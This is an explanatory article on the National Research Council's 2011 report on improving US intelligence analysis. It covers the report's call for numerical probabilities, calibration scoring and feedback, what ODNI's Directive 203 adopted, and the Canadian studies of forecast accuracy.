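# The National Research Council's 2011 report "Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow": its recommendations and what became of them

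## What the report was and what it asked for

The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* describes how research in psychology, decision science and related fields could improve the work of US intelligence analysts. The Council, the operating arm of the US academies of science and engineering, released the report in March 2011 at the request of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Its 13 authors made five recommendations and listed 18 actions that the agencies could begin at once. They wanted analysts to state the likelihood of an event as a number, agencies to compare those numbers with what happened, and every method of analysis to be tested.

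### Analysts, their customers and the request of 2008

When the National Research Council committee wrote its report, about 100,000 people worked in the intelligence community, the 16 agencies under the Director, and roughly 20,000 of them were analysts. Other staff intercept signals, take satellite pictures and run human sources. Analysts work out what the results mean. They weigh new information against earlier judgments, look for anomalies, consider rival explanations and tell officials what is probably going on and what may come next. Thomas Fingar (2011), in *Analysis in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, wrote that the purpose of analysis is to warn, reduce uncertainty and identify opportunities. He noted that explaining why a country is cheating on a treaty may help an official more than discovering that it cheats.

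The agencies call their readers customers, and the armed forces have long been the largest. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the list grew to include some 18,000 state, local and tribal police units, the federal health department and disaster relief agencies. These readers need different things. A commander preparing for battle wants to know the worst case and will accept false alarms. An official who hears of a 10 percent chance of an attack on a shopping centre has to decide whether to evacuate it, and needs the probability as much as the description of the threat.

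Congress created ODNI through the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, a response to the 2001 attacks and the war in Iraq, and gave the new Director a mandate to improve the quality of analysis. The agencies were then taking on many new analysts and training them mostly by apprenticeship. They already ran courses and lessons-learned reviews, but the National Research Council committee judged that these drew only weakly on the behavioural and social sciences. More than 40 major studies since 1947 had examined the agencies' failure to act as one body, but ODNI's 2008 request concerned how analysts think, alone and in groups, and what research could offer them.

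### The study

ODNI asked for a review of the evidence on individual and group judgment, on communication by analysts, and on analytic procedures that might improve either. The committee was to recommend practices as far as the evidence allowed, propose further research and identify obstacles to using the results. ODNI also told the committee to weigh the evidence by the type of study (such as a case study or a randomised trial) and by the people studied (such as intelligence analysts, experts in similar work or students). Intelligence collection, the organisation of the agencies and analysis in combat zones were outside the committee's scope.

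Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the National Research Council committee, which worked for 30 months. Its members included Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who had studied overconfidence among experts, and Fingar, who was ODNI's first deputy director for analysis from 2005 to 2008 and wrote about the reforms in *From Mandate to Results*. The committee held classified panels with working analysts from several agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency. At a public workshop in May 2009, it heard from people who had brought systematic evidence into medicine and Canadian intelligence. Each member also wrote or co-wrote a review of the research on one topic, and the Council published the reviews as a companion volume, *Intelligence Analysis: Behavioral and Social Scientific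 Foundations*.

Fingar was in charge of ODNI's reorganisation of analysis after 2005 and made many of the decisions about it. He thought the early results were good, but in a footnote to his chapter in that volume he called his judgments of how well the changes worked "largely subjective and impressionistic".

### Why experience teaches analysts so little

People learn from experience when they get prompt, unambiguous feedback and have proper incentives. The National Research Council committee considered this one of the best-established findings about human behaviour, and based its case on the observation that intelligence analysts rarely work under such conditions. Analysts forecast events far in the future and seldom find out how well they did or why.

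Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, is the skill that suffers most visibly. As Fischhoff explained in a summary for general readers, Live Better Magazine's *Science & Intelligence Analysis*, events to which a well-calibrated analyst gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time. If only 50 out of a hundred such events happen, the analyst is overconfident, and if 90 happen, underconfident. A single forecast reveals almost nothing about calibration, because an event with a 70 percent chance should fail to happen three times in ten, so the committee wanted feedback in large quantities.

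Some experts are well calibrated, notably weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers. They all regularly get good feedback on their judgments. Without it, experts and laypeople alike tend to become overconfident, and seniority does not prevent this. The committee cited work by Dawson and colleagues (1993) on doctors treating critically ill patients as a sign that experience can raise confidence faster than it raises performance.

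Several obstacles, most obviously secrecy, keep analysts from getting such feedback. An agency that examines its record openly may expose its sources or show how unsure it was, and outsiders then judge it on partial information. According to the National Research Council committee, analysts had warned of instability throughout the Soviet Union's final year and had correctly predicted the attempted coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. Many people still remember the end of the Cold War as an intelligence surprise.

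Hindsight bias, the exaggerated belief after an event that one could have predicted it, distorts the reviews that do take place. After Pearl Harbor and after September 2001, critics concluded that analysts should have seen the attack coming. The usual criticism, that analysts failed to "connect the dots", assumes that the agencies had the necessary information, and so draws attention away from other failures, such as never having collected it. In 1988 Hal Arkes, later a member of the committee, and colleagues reduced the bias among doctors who knew the correct diagnosis. They asked the doctors to list reasons why each of several other diagnoses might have been right, and only then to estimate what they would have thought before knowing the answer.

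Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of how carefully it was made. It particularly damages incentives, because analysts learn to hedge if their agency punishes every forecast that ends badly.

The hardest obstacle is that intelligence can change the events it predicts. A mistaken forecast of aggression can look correct if officials respond in ways that provoke it, and a sound warning can look false if officials heed it and prevent the attack. No single case can settle whether either has happened. The National Research Council committee pointed to medicine, where researchers handle similar delays and changing conditions by analysing many forecasts together. Pooling helps with chance errors, but it helps less if warnings regularly prompt action, because the errors then run in one direction and do not cancel out. The committee did not claim to have solved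 this problem, and gave research on such effects as one reason for keeping a database of forecasts.

### Two steps, five recommendations

The National Research Council committee proposed a two-part strategy. Intelligence agencies should first check their current and proposed methods against what scientists already know about how people think and work, and should not rely on methods that conflict with that knowledge or have only intuitive appeal. They should then test methods under conditions as close as possible to an analyst's normal day. The committee supported the second step with an example from medicine. Doctors routinely inserted catheters into the right side of the heart before a rigorous evaluation in 1996 found that the procedure increased mortality. The agencies had similarly adopted structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to limit bias, without systematically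 evaluating them.

The committee addressed all five recommendations to the Director, and attached to each a few actions that it thought cheap and quick.

| The Director should | Immediate actions |
|---|---|
| 1. Apply the findings and evidentiary standards of the behavioural and social sciences, with the help of a senior officer and an independent advisory committee | (1) Bring in outside experts for limited terms under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act; (2) place analysts in academic research settings; (3) build cells of behavioural and social science expertise across the agencies; (4) use such expertise in the IC Associates Program, a bridge to academic specialists; (5) issue a guide to analytic methods and to experts in each |
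| 2. Adopt scientifically validated methods and evaluate the performance of all methods | (6) Hold an "Analytical Olympics" in which analysts and methods compete to give the best-calibrated probabilities; (7) measure individual analysts' calibration and give them the results; (8) study current and past assessments for factors that go with accuracy |
| 3. Recruit, select, train, motivate and keep staff by evidence-based methods | (9) Teach all analysts the basics of well-founded methods such as probability and game theory; (10) assemble validated tests of ability and study which abilities go with good analysis; (11) have independent specialists review personnel practices; (12) develop on-the-job training in which all staff teach and learn |
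| 4. Require systematic evaluation of ways of collaborating | (13) Evaluate at least two collaborative methods in the field; (14) test tools such as A-Space, a shared online workspace; (15) build a database of features that might make analyses more effective |
| 5. Adopt evidence-based protocols so that analysts and customers understand each other | (16) Develop and test standard ways to state confidence in a judgment; (17) check how well requests convey what customers want; (18) check how internal review affects the meaning analysts intended |

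Three tasks in this list directly address the shortage of feedback: stating probabilities as numbers, scoring those numbers and returning the results to analysts, and testing methods against each other. Each depends on the one before. An agency cannot score the word "likely" until someone has decided what range of probabilities it covers, and it cannot compare methods without scores. It also needs to know who made each forecast and how, since a method may look good only because the best analysts favour it. Recommendation 2 therefore calls for a record of each analytic product's method, subject, conclusions and probabilities, along with the analysts' backgrounds and the collaborations behind it.

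Analysts will give candid numbers only if they trust their superiors to use those numbers for learning. The National Research Council committee acknowledged that outside critics could also use evidence gathered for internal purposes against the organisation, and it called evaluation a brave step for any organisation. It therefore wanted the Director to sponsor the work personally and to be the audience for the results.

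### What the evidence came from

Most of the research behind these proposals was on doctors, weather forecasters, gamblers and the subjects of laboratory experiments, rather than intelligence analysts. Evidence from inside the agencies was scarce, which was part of the committee's complaint. The main exception came from Canada. David Mandel, a government defence scientist there, described simple training that had improved analysts' performance. The classified panels told the committee about analysts' needs but did not test any method.

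Evidence from many occupations supports the claim that people without feedback become overconfident, and there is little reason to think intelligence analysts are exempt. It was much less certain whether a particular remedy would work inside an agency. A weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain learns the next day whether it rained, while an analyst who follows one closed regime may see only a handful of comparable events in a career. Fischhoff conceded this uncertainty in Live Better Magazine, writing that no basic science can guarantee successful application and that nothing replaces evaluating how well an approach works. The second half of the strategy was meant to supply this missing evidence.

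### What became of Recommendation 1

Recommendation 1 called for the staff and reporting needed to carry out the others: a senior officer for behavioural and social science reporting to the Director, an independent panel of scientists, and regular reports from each agency, perhaps every two years, on remaining problems and plans to fix them. There is no known public reply by ODNI to the 2011 report, and no known announcement that it appointed the officer or the panel.

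ODNI kept asking for advice. It commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, for which Koonin, Keller and colleagues (2013) wrote *Pathways to Cooperation*. The report examined how the agencies and social scientists could work together, and suggested looking for problems that interested both. ODNI then returned to the National Academies, as the Council's parent body now calls itself, for a "decadal survey", a method astronomers had used since 1964 to agree on research priorities for the next decade. The result was *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), the work of a 16-member committee under the psychologist Paul Sackett.

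That survey contains the best public evidence on how Recommendation 1 fared. The National Academies committee credited the agencies with real interest in the field, citing their research funding bodies, one of which had run forecasting tournaments from 2011 to 2015. But it found that the agencies' efforts "remain ad hoc in important ways", that many were one-offs, and that no office in the intelligence community existed mainly to look for promising social and behavioural research. This makes it unlikely that a senior officer was doing the job described in 2011, at least up to 2019. The committee's own suggestions included temporary posts for researchers under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and time in universities for analysts, which were the first two actions on the 2011 list. It made no recommendation about offices or panels because it had no empirical basis for one.

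The finding is limited because classification prevented the National Academies committee from learning in detail how the agencies used this research. The committee also could not obtain a count of their analysts. Work of the kind recommended in 2011 may have taken place without the committee's knowledge, and ODNI may have made appointments since.

The other two parts of the recommendation have only partial equivalents. ODNI and the National Academies organised an online forum, the Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group, where specialists from various disciplines answer ODNI's questions about national security. This is a narrower job than advising the Director on how well the agencies apply behavioural science. Each agency also sends ODNI a yearly report on its internal reviews of analytic products, according to a page archived in December 2020, but that duty comes from the 2004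 act and predates the recommendation. The reviews measure products against ODNI's analytic standards, now set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203. An analysis can meet standards of sourcing and argument even if its forecasts turn out wrong.

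## Stating probabilities as numbers

In Recommendation 2, the National Research Council committee wrote that every analysis "must include quantitative judgments of the probability and uncertainty" of the events it forecasts. Many intelligence analysts had resisted this demand for decades. The committee wanted analysts to write, for example, that there was a 75 percent chance that a country had a stockpile of biological weapons, or a 90 percent chance that a certain leader would still be in power at the end of the year.

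### Words without numbers

In 2007 the intelligence agencies stated probabilities in words. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the community's formal National Intelligence Estimates, printed a scale of terms running from "remote" to "almost certainly". It left out numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend". In an accompanying box, the Council explained that "likely" meant a better than even chance and "unlikely" a worse than even one. Analysts wrote "might" when they could not assess the likelihood, and "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event with serious consequences.

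The National Research Council committee replied that such a scale shows little more than the order of the words. People also interpret the same word differently in different settings. For example, "unlikely" suggests a different probability for a rain shower than for a surgical complication.

Sherman Kent, who helped found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described the problem in a 1964 essay, "Words of Estimative Probability". A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65 percent, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the sentence, their figures ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He proposed a table that gave each phrase a percentage and a margin. "Almost certain" was 93 percent, give or take about 6, "probable" was 75, give or take about 12, and "almost certainly not" was 7, give or take about 5. Kent called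 the colleagues who wanted such tables "mathematicians" and their opponents "poets". The CIA did not adopt the table.

Military planners had a similar experience before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. The Joint Chiefs of Staff used the word "fair" in their assessment of the plan, and others misread it. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites an account of a General Gray who was still troubled in 1977 that he had not insisted on numbers.

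The committee asked readers to consider two mutually exclusive events, one "unlikely" and the other with an "even chance" of happening. How likely is it that something else happens? The 2007 scale cannot be used to answer this. In 2015, ODNI assigned 20 to 45 percent to "unlikely" and 45 to 55 percent to an even chance. Because the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to 100 percent, the chance of something else could be anywhere from 0 percent (100 − 45 − 55) to 35 percent (100 − 20 − 45). The customer therefore cannot tell whether to ignore the other outcomes or prepare for them. If the analyst had written 30 and 50 percent, the customer could calculate that the remaining probability was 20 percent.

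Readers who combine several reports have to do sums of this kind regularly. Mandel, Dhami and colleagues (2021) point out in *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* that nobody teaches people to do arithmetic with words such as "likely".

### From a judgment to a number

The analyst must first define an event clearly enough that someone can later tell whether it happened. A North Korean test of a long-range missile within six months meets this standard, but "continued tension" is too vague.

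The next step is to elicit the probability by an established method, because people make predictable mistakes when they state one. They overstate low probabilities that are hard to express, give inconsistent answers to questions that are logically the same, and say "50" when they mean only that an event could go either way. Manger and van der Weide studied assessments from the training of Dutch military analysts in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (2025) and found the 50–50 judgments less rigorous and less useful to customers.

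The analyst then gives the reasons for the number and the assumptions behind it, so that customers know which developments should prompt a new analysis. The National Research Council committee also suggested checking whether customers understood the judgment, either by asking them what they took it to mean or by having a second analyst try to reconstruct it from a customer's version.

The committee took the charge of false precision seriously and offered three safeguards:

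- Analysts can attach a statement of confidence, as the National Intelligence Estimates already did.
- They can summarise the quality of the evidence, including the kind of data, the rigour of the review and the maturity of the underlying theory.
- They can run a sensitivity analysis, which shows how the probability moves when an assumption changes.

An analyst might put the chance of early elections at 70 percent if the economy grows by 7 percent, and at 60 percent if it grows by 3 percent. If both growth rates are plausible, the honest estimate is "60–70 percent".

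The committee rejected the argument that probability is too hard for analysts. Universities routinely teach it to master's students in business and public health, and representative samples of American 15- and 16-year-olds have given orderly probability judgments.

### The trial of 1976

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had already tried stating probabilities as numbers. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) recounts the attempt from declassified files and interviews. In the early 1970s, officials in the White House and the Pentagon complained that intelligence reports stated conclusions without qualification. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, pressed hardest for numbers. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director in May 1976, thought that if a weatherman could use them, an analyst could too.

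In January 1976 DIA began printing percentages in some of its reports to show how probable each judgment was. It added a letter from A to C for the analyst's confidence in the source material. At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers and received 128 replies. A majority favoured the percentages and said they increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgment. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. From July 1976 DIA put a percentage on every major judgment in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main product lines, and dropped the letters.

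This evidence was weak because about five in six readers did not reply, and the survey measured whether people liked the numbers, not whether they understood them. The increase in confidence could even support the critics, since the agency was not consistently tracking whether its percentages were right.

The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years more. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end but considers the departure of its sponsors one of the most important causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Few customers seem to have missed the numbers. In an April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 customers and producers of intelligence, nobody mentioned the experiments as an example to follow.

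Don Mathis, a DIA analyst who wrote some of the notices, acknowledged that the percentages "did not always work well". He blamed the failure to track accuracy and, in some cases, poor training. The 2011 committee asked for both training and tracking, so the trial was not a fair test of its proposal.

### Directive 203 and its table

The Iraq war revived the issue. In March 2005 a presidential commission on the faulty assessments of Iraq's weapons called for routine ways of "quantifying uncertainty". ODNI drafted standards in 2007 and 2008 but never approved them. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in June 2007, required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain it. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), written in about 2019 and later released by ODNI, the directive did not define those levels, and the agencies went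 on to define them in different ways.

ODNI replaced that version on 2 January 2015. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the new directive is called, analysts who express a likelihood must use one of these sets of terms:

| First set of words | Second set of words | Range |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
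| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The percentages are a third row in the original table, beneath the two rows of words. Marchio described numbers as an option while ODNI was still revising the text, so analysts can apparently use them. The directive falls short of Recommendation 2 because it does not require them to, so a customer who reads "likely" still cannot tell whether the analyst means 56 percent or 79 percent.

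Another rule bars analysts from putting a degree of likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. Likelihood is how probable the event is, and confidence is how strong the basis for the judgment is, given factors such as the quality of the sources and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

The distinction is harder to apply than to state. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) observe in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that analysts and decision makers often struggle to define confidence. The National Intelligence University paper gives an example of two inconsistent statements, that an invasion tomorrow is almost certain and that the analyst has low confidence in this judgment. An analyst with weak evidence should not have put the probability as high as 95 percent. Agencies were still issuing new guidance on confidence levels in December 2018.

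The 2011 report was probably one of several influences on the table in the new directive, but there is no sign that it shaped the rule on confidence. Marchio comes closest to linking the report to the directive. He wrote that the report "drew additional attention" to the problem, but he listed it after the 2005 commission and ODNI's own unapproved drafts, and he described the table as an adaptation of Kent's. The confidence rule grew out of complaints from senior customers about confusing statements. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director at ODNI, issued guidance that separated confidence from likelihood.

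ODNI has since amended the directive at least twice, first in August 2022 or later. The amendments strengthened the position of the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints and required yearly training in the standards. The cover notes list no change to the likelihood rules, and the amended text keeps the 2015 table. The Federation of American Scientists' online index, *Intelligence Community Directives*, listed no replacement for the directive in July 2026, but it also omits the amendments and may be out of date.

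The training rule addressed a gap, since the DoD Inspector General (2023), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that new analysts at four military organisations had received no training in the standards during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### How people read the official words

A table of probability words works only if writers and readers agree on what the words mean. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, 2018) describes a study in which 119 CIA analysts listed the phrases they used for probabilities and matched them to a partly red spinner. Each analyst used about eight phrases fairly consistently, but the group used 170 in total. Only 4 percent of 379 declassified National Intelligence Estimates from 1964 to 1994 contained numerical probabilities.

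Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), tested the official meanings of probability phrases. They asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, could substitute for each of eight phrases. They used the ratings to build a new scale that assigned every probability to the phrase that fitted it best. They then compared the new and official scales with the judgments of 27 British analysts, which fell within the American ranges 53 percent of the time, the ranges of Britain's Defence Intelligence 56 percent of the time, and the new scale's ranges 79 percent of the time.

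The American scale matched analysts' usage worst at its ends. "Remote" officially means 1 to 5 percent, but British analysts put "remote chance" at about 17 percent on average, and Canadian analysts put it at 23. Readers warned of a remote but catastrophic event could therefore think it several times more probable than the writer intended.

Part of this gap may come from the method. The analysts could rate only multiples of ten, none of which lies between 1 and 5 or between 95 and 99. The samples were also small and included no Americans or customers. When Ho and colleagues left out the extreme phrases, the American scale did about as well as theirs.

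Agencies could print the table in every report, but *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) notes that readers often ignore such guides. Putting the number in the sentence works better. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports an experiment in which 1,202 people were given probabilities as words, numbers, or both. Readers given numbers, with or without words, agreed more closely with the official meanings than readers given only words, and they distinguished better between low and high probabilities. An agency could therefore keep its familiar vocabulary and meet most of the committee's demand by adding a number to each verbal probability.

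Stating a probability as a number still leaves some ambiguity. Ho and colleagues point out that a reader may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much.

### False precision and deep uncertainty

If analysts can tell a 70 percent chance from a 75 percent chance, rounding their estimates should make their forecasts less accurate. Otherwise, the extra detail is noise and rounding should do no harm.

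The size of the loss follows from the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. When an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term reflects chance, which no forecaster can remove, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong number. Suppose an analyst rightly believes that an event has a 78 percent chance but writes "likely", and the customer reads this as 67.5 percent, the middle of the word's official range. The penalty is 0.105², or about 0.011, which raises the expected score from 0.172 to 0.183 (lower is better). This small loss recurs across thousands of forecasts.

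Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded the numbers into categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. Accuracy consistently fell. This is the best answer to the objection that numerical probabilities are falsely precise, because it shows that the forecasters' finer distinctions contained real information. It does not show that every analyst can make such distinctions, and tournament questions always have outcomes that can be checked.

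A deeper objection is that some judgments have no probability worth stating. Levin (2025), in *Re-envisioning and Calibrating Certainty, Probability, and Confidence in Qualitative Analytic Judgments*, gives the example of a man who has attended 4 of the 17 parties he was invited to. A simple estimate of the chance that he will attend the next one is about 24 percent. The estimate changes if one counts only parties given by his wife's friends, and again if one considers the weather. If a colleague invites him on a road trip for the first time, there is no record to count. Levin proposes that analysts map the arguments for such a judgment and rate their certainty in it, instead of working out a probability.

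The example shows that past frequencies rarely settle a question about one person or regime. But the National Research Council committee defined probability as the strength of an analyst's belief, which does not require a long record of similar cases. Analysts who avoid numbers face the same problem, because Directive 203 defines "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. Friedman and colleagues concluded that explicit probabilities are justifiable even for something as complex as world politics. Levin's objection is strongest when a judgment concerns an unprecedented event and can never be checked. In such cases, a wide range and a plain account of the reasoning may be the most an analyst can offer.

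### What numbers do to customers and analysts

Critics have also feared that customers would treat a percentage as a hard fact and act rashly on it. In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser's *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) found instead that participants who read numerical assessments were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of how officials behave in a crisis.

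*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than the probability itself, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation. This favours numbers in intelligence work, where analysts are supposed to inform a customer's decision without arguing for one. The experiments gave less support to the idea that numbers make forecasters more credible. Numbers increased credibility when a low-probability forecast turned out to be wrong, reduced it when such a forecast was accurate, and made no difference for high-probability forecasts.

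The clearest evidence against using numbers comes from Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, who found that participants who made their own probability estimates were more overconfident when they used numbers, especially if they were poor judges to begin with. An agency that required percentages and did nothing else might therefore make its weaker analysts worse. The researchers thought training could correct this. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), a study of 1,894 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

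In *Words or numbers?*, Dhami and Mandel (2020) argue for stating probabilities as numbers. Numbers are harder to elicit than words, and readers with poor numeracy may misunderstand them, but they argue that training and practice can reduce both problems, whereas the defects of words are built into the approach.

Some Canadian analysts were reluctant to use numbers partly because they worried that managers would judge their performance by them, since a number is easy to test. The 2011 committee did want numbers largely so that agencies could score them.

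## Scoring judgments and giving analysts feedback

The National Research Council committee wanted the intelligence agencies to record their forecasts in a database, along with how analysts had made each one, and to annotate the reports already in their archive, the Library of National Intelligence. Researchers could then look for features associated with accurate forecasts, such as the make-up of the team or the level of classification.

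Analysts would also receive their own calibration results. The National Research Council committee wanted agencies to use them for learning, not to assign blame. It hoped to discourage both overconfidence, which can help an analyst win an argument, and underconfidence, which can help an analyst avoid responsibility.

### How the scores work

Suppose an analyst gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance, and six of them happen. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.2 for each event that happened and 0.8 for each that did not, so the Brier score, the average of the squared gaps, is

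(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

Saying 60 percent every time would have scored better, at 0.24. Suppose a colleague gives 90 percent to five of the same events, all of which happen, and 20 percent to the other five, one of which happens. The colleague scores 0.085.

An analyst who says 60 percent every time is perfectly calibrated, because 60 percent of the events happened, but a customer learns nothing about which events to prepare for. The colleague is slightly underconfident, since the events given 90 percent all happened, but separates likely events from unlikely ones far better. A standard formula splits the score into these parts:

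Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Uncertainty is the share of events that happened multiplied by the share that did not, here 0.6 × 0.4. The other two terms require grouping the forecasts by stated probability and calculating how often the events in each group happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap between that frequency and the stated probability. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that frequency and the overall rate of 60 percent.

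| Forecasts for the ten events | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 60% for all | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for five, 20% for five | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.005 | 0.085 |

Analysts can reduce calibration error by adjusting the probabilities they assign, but better discrimination requires better information or a better understanding of the subject. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is unfair to compare the raw scores of analysts who answered different questions.

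### The Canadian programme

The committee's main example of scoring inside an intelligence organisation came from Canada. Alan Barnes directed the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, the Canadian government's strategic analysis unit. His analysts recorded a number for each verbal forecast, such as 9/10 for "almost certain", though customers saw only the words. According to David Mandel's account in the magazine Policy Options, Barnes was already tracking the outcomes when they met, and Mandel offered to do the statistics.

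Mandel spoke at the National Research Council committee's workshop in May 2009. The committee later wrote that parts of Canadian intelligence had a strategy for giving analysts feedback on their judgments, and that simple training had significantly improved performance. Mandel's slides for the talk, *Canadian Perspectives* (2009), describe two separate studies, neither of which tested feedback on forecasts.

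In one study, 32 trainees on military intelligence courses took a 20-minute lesson in Bayesian reasoning, which means revising a probability given new evidence. One example was a man who tests positive for explosive residue in an area where 10 percent of people are insurgents. The test is positive for 90 percent of insurgents and 40 percent of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 90 insurgents and 360 others would test positive, so the chance that he is an insurgent is 90/450, or 20 percent. After the lesson, the trainees did better on an artificial classification task. The study had no comparison group, and Mandel had yet to check whether the skill lasted a week.

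In the other study, Mandel scored 580 forecasts by nine analysts in Barnes's division. He rated the forecasts "good to excellent" but called the causes of their quality "currently unknown". The committee therefore claimed more than the slides support, unless Mandel described a feedback scheme aloud.

The published results were stronger. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts in the division made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes. The Brier score was 0.074, with uncertainty of 0.240, discrimination of 0.182 and calibration error of 0.016. The ten events above have the same uncertainty, so the scores are comparable, and the Canadian analysts did slightly better than the imaginary colleague, who scored 0.085. About 94 percent of their forecasts were above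 50 percent for events that happened or below 50 percent for events that didn't.

The analysts' remaining errors were mostly due to underconfidence. Events they judged likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they judged unlikely happened less often. They were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policy. Mandel and Barnes suggested that analysts grow cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, but they were no less underconfident.

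Underconfidence of this kind is easy to correct on paper. Mandel and Barnes moved each stated probability *f* away from 50 percent with the formula

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

With *a* set at 2.2, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92 percent. This adjustment cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. A simpler version used only the points on the division's scale, turning 75 percent into 90 and 90 into 100, and left a gap of 4.6 points. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose *a* to fit the same forecasts. A rule that turns 90 percent into certainty would also be hard to defend once one of those forecasts proved wrong. Mandel and Barnes advised other agencies to study their own records before trying anything similar. They also warned that officials who already consider their analysts timid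 might adjust the corrected forecasts again.

The study scored 1,514 of the 3,881 judgments in the division's reports. It did not score explanations or conditional forecasts, which made up about 40 percent of the judgments. It also left out 372 forecasts that used words such as "could", which were too vague to turn into numbers, and about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, which had no clear outcome. When Mandel and Barnes counted the vague forecasts as 50 percent, the Brier score worsened only slightly, to 0.097. Managers and colleagues had reviewed the forecasts before publication, so the results describe one division's whole process, not the unaided skill of its analysts.

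A good record might also mean that the questions were easy. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) looked for signs of this in a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. It scored 2,013 of them by translating verbal probabilities into numbers; the other 44 percent were too imprecise to score. The scored forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The reports' key judgments were as accurate as the rest, and forecasts made with near certainty, presumably the easiest, discriminated less well than the others.

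*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of this work and found that forecasts were substantially less accurate if readers relied on their own interpretations of the probability words. Customers who never saw the numbers may therefore have received worse forecasts than the analysts made.

The Canadian studies show that an agency can score ordinary intelligence reports and that at least one group of analysts forecast well, but not that scoring made the analysts better. Mandel and Barnes suggested that feedback could make cautious analysts more decisive, but did not test this.

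### Training analysts to be calibrated

In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course took three to four hours and included six practice tests with feedback. It taught analysts to imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, and to check their confidence with an imaginary bet. An analyst who is 80 percent sure of an answer imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if the answer is right and spinning a wheel that has an 80 percent chance of paying $1,000. An analyst who prefers the wheel should lower their confidence below 80 percent.

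Before and after the course, the analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions about the populations of cities and gave 20 ranges that they were 90 percent sure contained the right figure. Across both tasks, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 33 to 19 percentage points. All the improvement came from the ranges, which had been much too narrow. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were underconfident before the course and more underconfident after it.

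Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had mainly lowered the analysts' confidence, without making them better at judging how much they knew. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. If the course also lowered confidence in real forecasts, it could harm analysts like those in Barnes's division, who were already too cautious. That remains uncertain, because the study used general-knowledge questions, had no comparison group and usually retested people within days.

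More encouragingly, two minutes of training helped national security officials in Friedman's 2025 study. A lesson that makes people more cautious can help overconfident officials, but an agency has to measure whether its own analysts are overconfident or underconfident before it chooses a lesson.

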